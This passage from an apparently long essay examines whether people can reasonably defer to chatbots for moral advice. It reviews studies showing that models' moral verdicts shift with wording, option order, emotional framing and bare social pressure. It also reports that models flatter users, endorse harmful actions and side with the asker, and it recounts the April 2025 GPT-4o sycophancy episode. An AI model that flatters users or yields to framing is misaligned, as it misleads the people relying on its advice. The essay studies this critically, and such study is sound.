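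Someone else often bears that risk. If Dana decides badly, her friend buys the house with an unfaithful husband, or learns something she had wanted not to know. If Dana insists on working it out alone to improve her own moral understanding, she imposes that risk on her friend. Sliwa makes a similar point about the drowning child, for whom it hardly matters whether the rescuer earns full moral credit.

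Enoch agrees that deference feels "fishy" and suggests that this has to do with the emotions involved in moral judgment. We expect people to be moved by what makes a particular act wrong, such as a friend's humiliation, rather than by a general wish to avoid whatever is wrong. Someone who defers may have only that general wish, which explains the discomfort but doesn't make deference a mistake.

The defenders of deferring have the better case on what to do, at least when someone else could get hurt and the adviser really is more reliable. The critics are probably right that something is lost, but both Hills and Howell allow that deferring can still be the best option. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do in practice than it first appears. They mostly disagree about whether the adviser is more reliable and whether the asker can know this.

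### Checking a moral adviser

Sarah McGrath, in work that Sliwa discusses, argues that we can't check moral advisers the way we can check a weather forecaster, by looking out of the window the next day. To find out how often someone gets hard moral questions right, you need to know the right answers, and you can only get those through your own moral reasoning. McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, adds that people who accept a moral view without access to the reasons behind it can't defend it when asked, although we normally expect people to be able to.

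Sliwa replies that McGrath's test would be useless for finding experts of any kind. A patient can't check a doctor by asking what causes allergies, because the question is controversial and so has no agreed answer to compare with. People also have no independent check on their own moral judgment, so the lack of one can't be a reason to prefer their own judgment to a friend's. And people accept one another's word about mathematics and about what they saw, though they can check these only with their own reasoning and senses.

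She proposes the weaker condition that you have some reason to believe the adviser is reliable on the particular question. You may have seen this friend judge well before and know that she has thought about the issue. Someone you trust may have recommended her, or she may have given reasonable answers to related questions. Howell similarly allows for testing an adviser on matters you can judge for yourself and then deferring on one you can't.

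Sliwa is right that a strict demand for independent tests would rule out far too much. But the evidence she accepts instead is much easier to get for a friend than for a chatbot. Dana has known her sister for decades, has seen how she treats people and has a fair idea of what she wants. People also usually notice when a sister changes her mind. With a chatbot, Dana has only its replies and the company's reputation. Past replies are weaker evidence than they seem, because the company may since have changed the model, the system prompt or what the memory feature supplies.

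Comparing a chatbot's answers with one another can expose contradictions, but consistent advice may still be bad.

### Machines designed to give moral advice

Philosophers were proposing machines to give moral advice before ChatGPT existed. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) described software that would take a person's principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend what those principles imply. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who judges everyone by the same standard, their adviser would work from each user's values. Howell would call relying on it derivative deference, one of the less troubling kinds. Giubilini and Savulescu argued that the adviser would strengthen people's autonomy by helping them live up to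 values they already hold.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objected that such a system leaves the user too passive, because once the principles are set, the machine does the reasoning and the user has no prompt to reconsider them. They proposed an assistant that would instead question users about whether they have their facts right, what they mean by their terms and whether their conclusions follow, and would leave the decision to them. This design addresses much of Hills's concern, because users practice the abilities that make up moral understanding.

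Yuxin Liu and colleagues (2022) drew on moral psychology to criticise the proposal for an artificial moral adviser, which assumes that people can give the software a stable set of values. If Dana ranks honesty above loyalty on Monday and below it on Friday, software that consistently applies Monday's ranking may not serve her well on Friday. They also doubted that people would respond to the recommendations as the proposal assumes.

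An ordinary chatbot doesn't fully match either design. It doesn't normally ask for the user's principles before it answers. Dana could ask it to question her rather than advise her, and she would probably defer to it less. But questions can also influence people. "How will she feel when she finds out you knew?" and "How sure are you of what you saw?" are both fair, but someone asked only the first is more likely to speak up.

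### How people rate AI moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran a similar comparison in 2023, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026). In a blind test of ChatGPT's advice against Appiah's, experienced professionals could not say which was more useful, and randomly chosen participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. In a further study, people who at first resisted a chatbot's advice became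 more accepting after they saw the quality of its reasoning.

The results show that the advice satisfies readers. This is some reason to trust the adviser, since one whose replies struck most people as callous or stupid would deserve little trust. The results also make it more plausible that people will defer, because deferring is easier when the advice sounds wise.

These results don't show that the advice is right, for the reason McGrath gives. Participants had no answer key and could only judge the advice by their own moral views and by how well it was written. Suppose that 60% of readers think a letter writer should keep a secret, 40% think she should reveal it, and everyone prefers whichever reply agrees with them. Readers will then choose the reply that favours secrecy 60% of the time, even if secrecy is wrong. There is no evidence that this happened in the Wharton test, but a preference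 of 59.6% can't rule it out.

Appiah similarly attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found through its broad training, and Terwiesch agreed. An average of many people's opinions could be quite reliable on everyday questions, where most people judge well. It would be less useful on questions that most people get wrong, which are the ones where an expert could help most. Chatbot training also rewards replies that people approve of, so high approval is roughly what one would expect whether or not the advice is sound.

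Participants were also reading about a stranger's problem, so these tests can't show how people would rate advice about their own conduct. A reader with nothing at stake may prefer balanced advice, while the person who wrote the letter might prefer to hear that she did nothing wrong.

People may also trust machines because they believe machines have no ulterior motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on AI systems that uphold existing moral rules rather than make moral decisions. Consumers rated AI more favourably than humans in this role, and the paper attributes this preference to that belief. The belief is reasonable about the software itself, which has no use for money or status. But the company that writes a chatbot's instructions may want something from the user, and people who look for motives only in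 the machine could miss it. The finding may not apply to advice, since the paper also notes that consumers generally resist AI as a moral decision-maker.

### Deferring to an adviser that can be steered

Even the defenders of deference require a reliable adviser, or at least some reason to think the adviser reliable. A simple model shows what steering does to that condition. Let $p$ be the probability that Dana judges wrongly on her own, $e$ the probability that the chatbot's advice is wrong when nothing has steered it, and $e'$ the probability that it is wrong when something has. If a share $s$ of answers have been steered, deferring lowers her risk of error only if

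$$(1-s)\,e + s\,e' < p$$

If $p = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$, as before, and steered advice is wrong 60% of the time, deferring makes Dana less likely to be wrong only when fewer than one answer in five is steered. If 30% of answers are steered, she would be wrong 25% of the time by deferring and 20% of the time by judging for herself.

Now suppose she can spot a share $d$ of the steered answers and falls back on her own judgment when she does. Her risk of error becomes

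$$(1-s)\,e + s\,[(1-d)\,e' + d\,p]$$

With 30% of answers steered, catching half of them brings her risk down to 19%, slightly better than judging alone. If she catches all of them, it falls to 13%. (This assumes that she never mistakes a sound answer for a steered one, and that steering is no more common on the questions she finds hardest.)

Deferring to a steerable chatbot can be reasonable if harmful steering is rare or if the asker can usually detect it. Human friends respond to wording and flattery too, and people still sensibly ask them for advice. Some steering improves the advice, as when a system prompt instructs a counselling app to ask about violence at home before recommending that a couple stay together.

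Dana has little basis for believing either. She doesn't know how often chatbots' answers are steered on questions like hers, and a reply steered by a system prompt or something in memory may show no sign of it. Sliwa suggests asking an adviser "What makes you think so?", which is an easy way to find out whether a friend is joking or hasn't thought the matter through. But when Dana asks a chatbot, the same model writes the explanation under the same instructions, so a fluent explanation is only weak evidence that the advice wasn't steered.

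On Sliwa's account, Dana therefore has no good reason to think the chatbot is reliable on this question, even if it has advised her well before. Enoch's duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing doesn't clearly favour deferring either, because Dana can't tell whether deferring would raise or lower that risk. But almost any adviser would be an improvement for someone whose own judgment is very poor, such as Sliwa's man at the lake.

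Dana can still use the reply as advice by checking its facts and deciding whether its reasons persuade her. She then depends less on the verdict, but she may still miss whatever the chatbot leaves out. If the chatbot's instructions discourage it from mentioning that the friend might rather not know, Dana may find every reason in the reply sound and still make the wrong choice.

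## How the wording of a question changes the verdict

Deferring to a chatbot makes less sense the more often something other than the facts of the case influences its answers. Wording is one of the easier influences to test, because researchers can reword a question without changing the facts and see whether the verdict changes.

### Chance, wording and new moral facts

A verdict can change because of chance, the wording of the question or a new moral fact, and the person asking may not be able to tell which. Only sensitivity to wording is a defect of moral judgment. New moral facts should affect the advice. If Dana adds that her friend once asked never to hear about an affair, an adviser that ignored this would be more consistent but worse. Random variation is a problem for anyone who treats a single reply as final, but when the reasons on each side are nearly balanced, either answer may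 be acceptable, and the variation doesn't favour anyone. Wording can push the answer in a particular direction, so whoever phrases the question can influence the verdict without giving a reason.

Researchers can measure how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance by repeating the same question, but it is harder to ensure that rewording the question doesn't change the morally relevant facts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if a model could reasonably interpret two paraphrases differently, giving them different answers isn't evidence of failure. Opposite questions are a cleaner test because a chatbot that answers yes to one must answer no to the other to be consistent.

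Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately changed morally relevant details in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. Other versions spell out the benefit of breaking the moral rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the decision-maker's own family. The researchers asked 22 models about each version 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options, so that the effects of chance and layout would largely average out. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Some of this may be good judgment, since many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers. But vividly describing suffering that the reader could already infer is closer to framing, so the boundary between good judgment and susceptibility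 to framing isn't always clear.

### Rewriting quarrels from Reddit

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) each judge 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that there was no verdict to give.

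Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

- Three had surface edits, such as a missing sentence or an added remark about the weather.
- Two changed the point of view. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept "I" but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?"
- Six added a persuasive cue, such as a claim that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

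Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that each preserved the core conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts.

To measure chance, the researchers ran every original post three times and also collected 15 answers from each model on 200 posts. They summarised the 15 answers as normalized entropy:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of answers giving verdict $k$. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they spread evenly over every verdict. Suppose 12 of the 15 answers blame the other party and 3 blame no one. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the three unused verdicts add nothing, so with natural logarithms

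$$NE = \frac{-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2)}{\ln 5} \approx \frac{0.50}{1.61} \approx 0.31$$

The models' averages were well below that, from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek. An alteration was more likely to flip the verdict when entropy was high. The predicted probability of a flip was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, at an entropy of about 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4.

The table gives the share of verdicts that each kind of alteration flipped. The last column gives the share of original posts that did not get the same verdict in all three identical runs.

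| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues | Disagreement among identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise, because 7.5% is below 8.3%. This comparison understates the effect a little. The last column counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas a flip means one new answer differs from the most common of the three. If a model gives a minority verdict one time in ten, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a new answer will differ from the most common one only about 12% of the time. So trivial edits probably do have a small effect, especially on GPT-4.1.

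Chance can't explain the 24.3% for point of view. About 38% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts through the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Some of these flips may be reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close two people are, and a sensible judge may discount a first-person account as one-sided. The researchers also tailored the models' instructions to each format, which may have contributed to the flips.

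Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were the least stable. Changes in wording flipped 54.0% of the former and 50.6% of the latter, but only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. In 58% of flips, the narrator went from blameless to blamed or the reverse. A chatbot is therefore most sensitive to wording in borderline cases, which are probably the ones where people most want a second opinion.

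Persuasive cues are harder to interpret because some of them are evidence. For example, a narrator's admission of having reacted this way before is relevant. Saying that other people blamed the narrator caused the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, models blamed them slightly more often, by 1.9 points.

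In one post, the narrator's girlfriend often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When the narrator is making tea, she asks for an Earl Grey. The narrator asks whether she is sure and gently tries to dissuade her. She is upset because she feels judged and thinks she won't be able to talk about it if she becomes anxious later. With the original closing question, which was whether the narrator was in the wrong, three of the four models blamed no one and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When that question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the narrator, whom Claude called "paternalistic".

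The tea, the nudge and the girlfriend's reaction were all the same, and the narrator's later confidence has little bearing on whether the nudge was wrong. A human reader, though, might also like someone less for seeming so sure of being right.

### Changing the form of the answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while leaving the post unchanged. For 1,200 original and altered posts, they compared three structured prompts: verdict first, explanation first, and the same instructions moved into the system prompt. The verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the most consistent model when the researchers repeated a question, changed 39% of its verdicts on unaltered posts when the instructions moved to the system prompt.

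In a fourth condition, the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, and another model sorted their replies. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. On unaltered posts, 21% of the replies gave no verdict. The rest often offered support and practical advice, which may partly reflect a tendency to side with the user.

This condition is the closest to ordinary use, since Dana doesn't give ChatGPT a list of verdicts to choose from. Tests that force a verdict may therefore make chatbots look sterner than they are with real users. The exact figures depend on the model that sorted the replies into five categories, which was hard to do. Two human annotators chose the same category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

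The paper also concludes that instructions matter more than changes to the story, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4.1's verdicts on the 1,200 posts were split equally among four types. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict, so the 1,200 posts included a larger share of fragile cases.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

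The order of the options matters too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven values, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. The researchers checked the answers for *transitivity*, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. Without it, no ranking can represent the choices. They tested each model on six sets of examples. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or whether one existed. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad for xAI's Grok.

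The figure of 26 out of 30 overstates the problem, because each ranking depends on 21 pairs and a single close pair can change it. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. Another limitation is that the researchers had to read the answer from the first token, with the models' reasoning switched off. When they averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible, stable ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can therefore make a model look steadier than it is for a person who asks once, a problem that affects other studies too.

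A model can also become more consistent without giving better advice. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels, with the model judging its own arguments. Afterwards, reversing the options flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model picked the correct moral of a fable less often (53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%) and accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

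### A lean towards inaction and towards "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, the researchers gave 13 realistic moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 Americans.

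The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people, and whether or not acting broke a moral rule. Psychologists call this omission bias. It isn't obviously an error, since many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, but that view can't easily explain a reluctance to act when acting breaks no rule.

The bias towards answering "no" is harder to defend. In a second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found that a model's recommendation could depend on which option the question named, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. If Dana asks "Should I tell her?" and then "Should I keep quiet?", a chatbot with this bias might say no both times, advising against whichever option she named. GPT-4o was an exception to this bias in an earlier version of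 the paper by Cheung and colleagues.

Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the version with only pre-training had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that, at least for Llama, the biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

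The bias may not be limited to moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a tendency to agree and instead found a lean towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) followed up this work with ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The study used 20 dilemmas, mostly taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and about 1.35 million trials. Each model had to say whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action.

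Huang noticed that an inconsistent pair of answers could have several causes. The model may be drawn to the word "no" itself, or to whichever option comes last in "Answer only with yes or no". To separate them, Huang also ran the questions with "no or yes". If $d_1$ is the inconsistency with "yes" first and $d_2$ the inconsistency with "no" first, then

$$\text{word} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

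The scale runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off, $d_1$ was −0.91, close to the maximum bias. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so $d_2$ must have been about −0.49. When the model reasoned first, $d_1$ moved 0.70 closer to zero.

Some of the newest models had a different bias. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly consistent, at −0.08, when it didn't reason. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model leaned towards the affirmative verdict, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. This lean was 0.42. It may depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose", because when Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite action, the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

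All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such bias, although with several tests on each, a few of these results could be due to chance. Every component was small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, but newer models in general were not reliably less biased than older ones.

Much of the problem seems to come from forcing the answer into one word. When Huang asked models to decide in their own words, they chose a course of action 97.5% of the time. Their decisions also agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was (median correlation 0.87). This is fairly reassuring for Dana, who gets paragraphs rather than a bare "no". Free-form replies to Reddit posts often gave no verdict, but Huang told the models that they had to decide. Even a clear reply might have been different if the user had asked about the opposite action.

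### Emotional wording and pressure

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to short descriptions of contested acts. In one, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and feels either joy or remorse about it. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them. The smallest models' ratings shifted most. Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither kind of emotion moved the average by more than a quarter of a point. These averages understate how much individual ratings changed, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

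In a second dataset, which paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, adding an emotion reversed their ranking in up to 20% of groups for the most sensitive model, but in only 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse made acts seem more acceptable to the models. Remorse may be a reason to forgive someone, but it doesn't obviously make the act itself better.

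Morally charged wording can have a larger effect. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) studied how models choose which patient should receive medical treatment, describing facts about the patients' wealth, race or caregiving in either neutral or moralised terms. With moralised wording, GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time. For GPT-5.2, the effect was mostly limited to facts about wealth, where it changed its choice twice as often.

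Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested pressure that comes with no reasons. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer and counted how often the models switched to it. The models were mostly older ones, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-24B. Pressure towards the answer that the test counted as correct could help, and pressure away from it could do harm, so the researchers compared the two:

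$$A = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure}}{\text{share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure}}$$

A model that can tell good pressure from bad should score above 1. On factual questions, models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones, and their individual scores averaged 1.58. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones, and their scores averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure about equally often whether it pushes them toward a right answer or a wrong one.

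There is a simpler explanation, though. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the test's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, it has no basis for treating helpful and misleading pressure differently, so the two shares should be about equal. The experiment does show that bare claims of support often change moral answers. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o changed 13% of its right answers and GPT-4o-mini changed 68%.

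### Comparison with people

People's moral judgments also shift with wording, so it might seem unfair to hold this against chatbots. In *valence framing*, for instance, people judge a choice differently when they read about lives saved rather than lives lost. In their meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) note that such effects have raised doubts about the reliability of moral judgment in general.

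A fair comparison has to give people and models the same questions. Cheung and colleagues did this and found that models were far more sensitive to wording than people were. This is the best evidence that chatbots do worse than people, but the models tested are now old. Huang's newer results don't show whether current models are also more sensitive than people, because the study compared models with themselves. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether, in general, order and wording affect models more than they affect people.

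Sauter and Schirmer found less difference between people and models in their survey of 132 people. Making the victim a family member or friend shifted people's judgments by 12 percentage points, vivid suffering by about 10 and an explicit benefit by 8. These shifts are within the range of most models, but most models responded most to the explicit benefit, which moved people least. Because these details are morally relevant, the result is better evidence about whether models share people's priorities than about whether wording misleads models.

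Saim and Jiang report that people didn't show the models' pattern of emotional shifts, but they tested only four people, on 100 situations. Each person also rated all three versions of every situation, so anyone who noticed the repetition could try to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately.

If chatbots are no more sensitive to wording than people are, a chatbot would be about as useful as another friend to talk to. But deferring to an adviser makes sense only if the adviser is more reliable than the person asking. Dana also words her own question, probably after she has started leaning one way. A friend who knows the couple can look past her phrasing, but a chatbot may have little else to go on.

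## Advice that takes the asker's side

A chatbot's verdict can depend on whose side of the story it receives. In moral advice, sycophancy means endorsing the asker's conduct or self-image when the case doesn't warrant it. Suppose Dana knew that her friend's husband was having an affair and didn't tell her friend. The friend bought a house with him, learned a month later that Dana had known, and stopped speaking to her. Dana asks a chatbot, "Was I wrong not to tell her?" A sycophantic reply might assure Dana that she did what felt right and that her friend is really angry with the husband.

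A reply can be kind without being sycophantic. It could acknowledge that Dana was in a painful position and still point out that her friend made a huge financial decision without knowing something Dana knew. Agreeing with the asker isn't sycophantic either when the asker deserves it. If the friend had once asked never to hear about an affair, a chatbot could reasonably answer that Dana did nothing wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only "inappropriate agreement", where the reply validates something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

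A reply can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy. It is harder to detect than agreement with a false fact, because someone first has to judge whether the user did something wrong.

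### How training on approval can produce flattery

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how a chatbot trained on raters' preferences can develop a strong tendency to agree with users, even when the raters only mildly prefer agreement.

In this training, the model that learns raters' preferences (the reward model) gives each reply a score $r$, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. In the most widely used version,

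$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters compare a reply that excuses Dana with one that criticises her and prefer the excuse 60% of the time. The excuse then scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

Engineers next train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

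$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot originally excused Dana 40% of the time, it will do so 50% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and about 84% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that all the excuses score the same.)

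In this example, the raters found one reply a little nicer than the other and the engineers wanted a chatbot that people would like, but nobody intended to build one that flatters its users.

The same training reduces sycophancy when replies that correct the user score higher than replies that agree. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The share could well be higher for moral questions, where raters can't look up the right answer.

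Whether raters prefer moral flattery seems to depend on who they are and what they are rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined three datasets of human preferences. Overall, the preferred reply was only slightly more likely to be the more validating one, by between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and often the validation was appropriate. The datasets differed more when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, and 3.4 points among crowdworkers in an Anthropic dataset. In the third dataset, annotators from five countries slightly preferred less validation, by 2.3 points.

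This pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training produces more sycophancy when the people who ask the questions also rate the replies. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings in chat apps are a risky source of training data, because users are rating advice about their own conduct.

Companies can also have a model grade the replies, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an automated grader whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It was about three percentage points more prone to inappropriate agreement than a version trained with instructions that played those values down. The effect is modest, given that the researchers chose those values because they were likely to produce it. Adding a profile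 of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement more, by about seven points on average across 14 models.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, even though the company's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

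The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

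In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the longer account, OpenAI added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

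The episode closely matches the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but it doesn't test that mechanism in isolation. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is better evidence that a company can unintentionally release a chatbot that flatters users, and that asking users whether they like it may not reveal the problem.

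### How often chatbots side with the asker

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, on 11,587 prompts. The models endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 r/AmItheAsshole posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

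The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. Human replies to general requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports how much each model differed from that baseline. The average difference was 48, which would put the models at about 87%.

However, the percentages for general advice and harmful actions leave out replies that took no explicit position. For the median model, this left only 885 of 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of 6,560 harmful actions. So a typical model explicitly endorsed perhaps a tenth of all harmful actions, rather than half. In a 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue that this way of counting is conservative, because a chatbot that helps with a plan without objecting has implicitly endorsed it. The results held up when the researchers counted implicit endorsement too.

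The comparison on the Reddit posts also makes people look stricter than they are. The human endorsement rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned, and individual commenters presumably disagreed with some of those verdicts. Reddit's voters may have unusual standards, although the results were similar with judgments from paid crowdworkers. A model that is lenient towards everyone would do badly on this test even without special sympathy for the person asking.

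Giving a model both sides of a quarrel deals with some of these problems. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this in May 2026 with 1,000 pairs of posts. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Each model had to say whether the narrator was at fault. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model cleared both narrators, in the ordinary chat app and in the interface that programmers use.

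| Model | Chat app | Programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |

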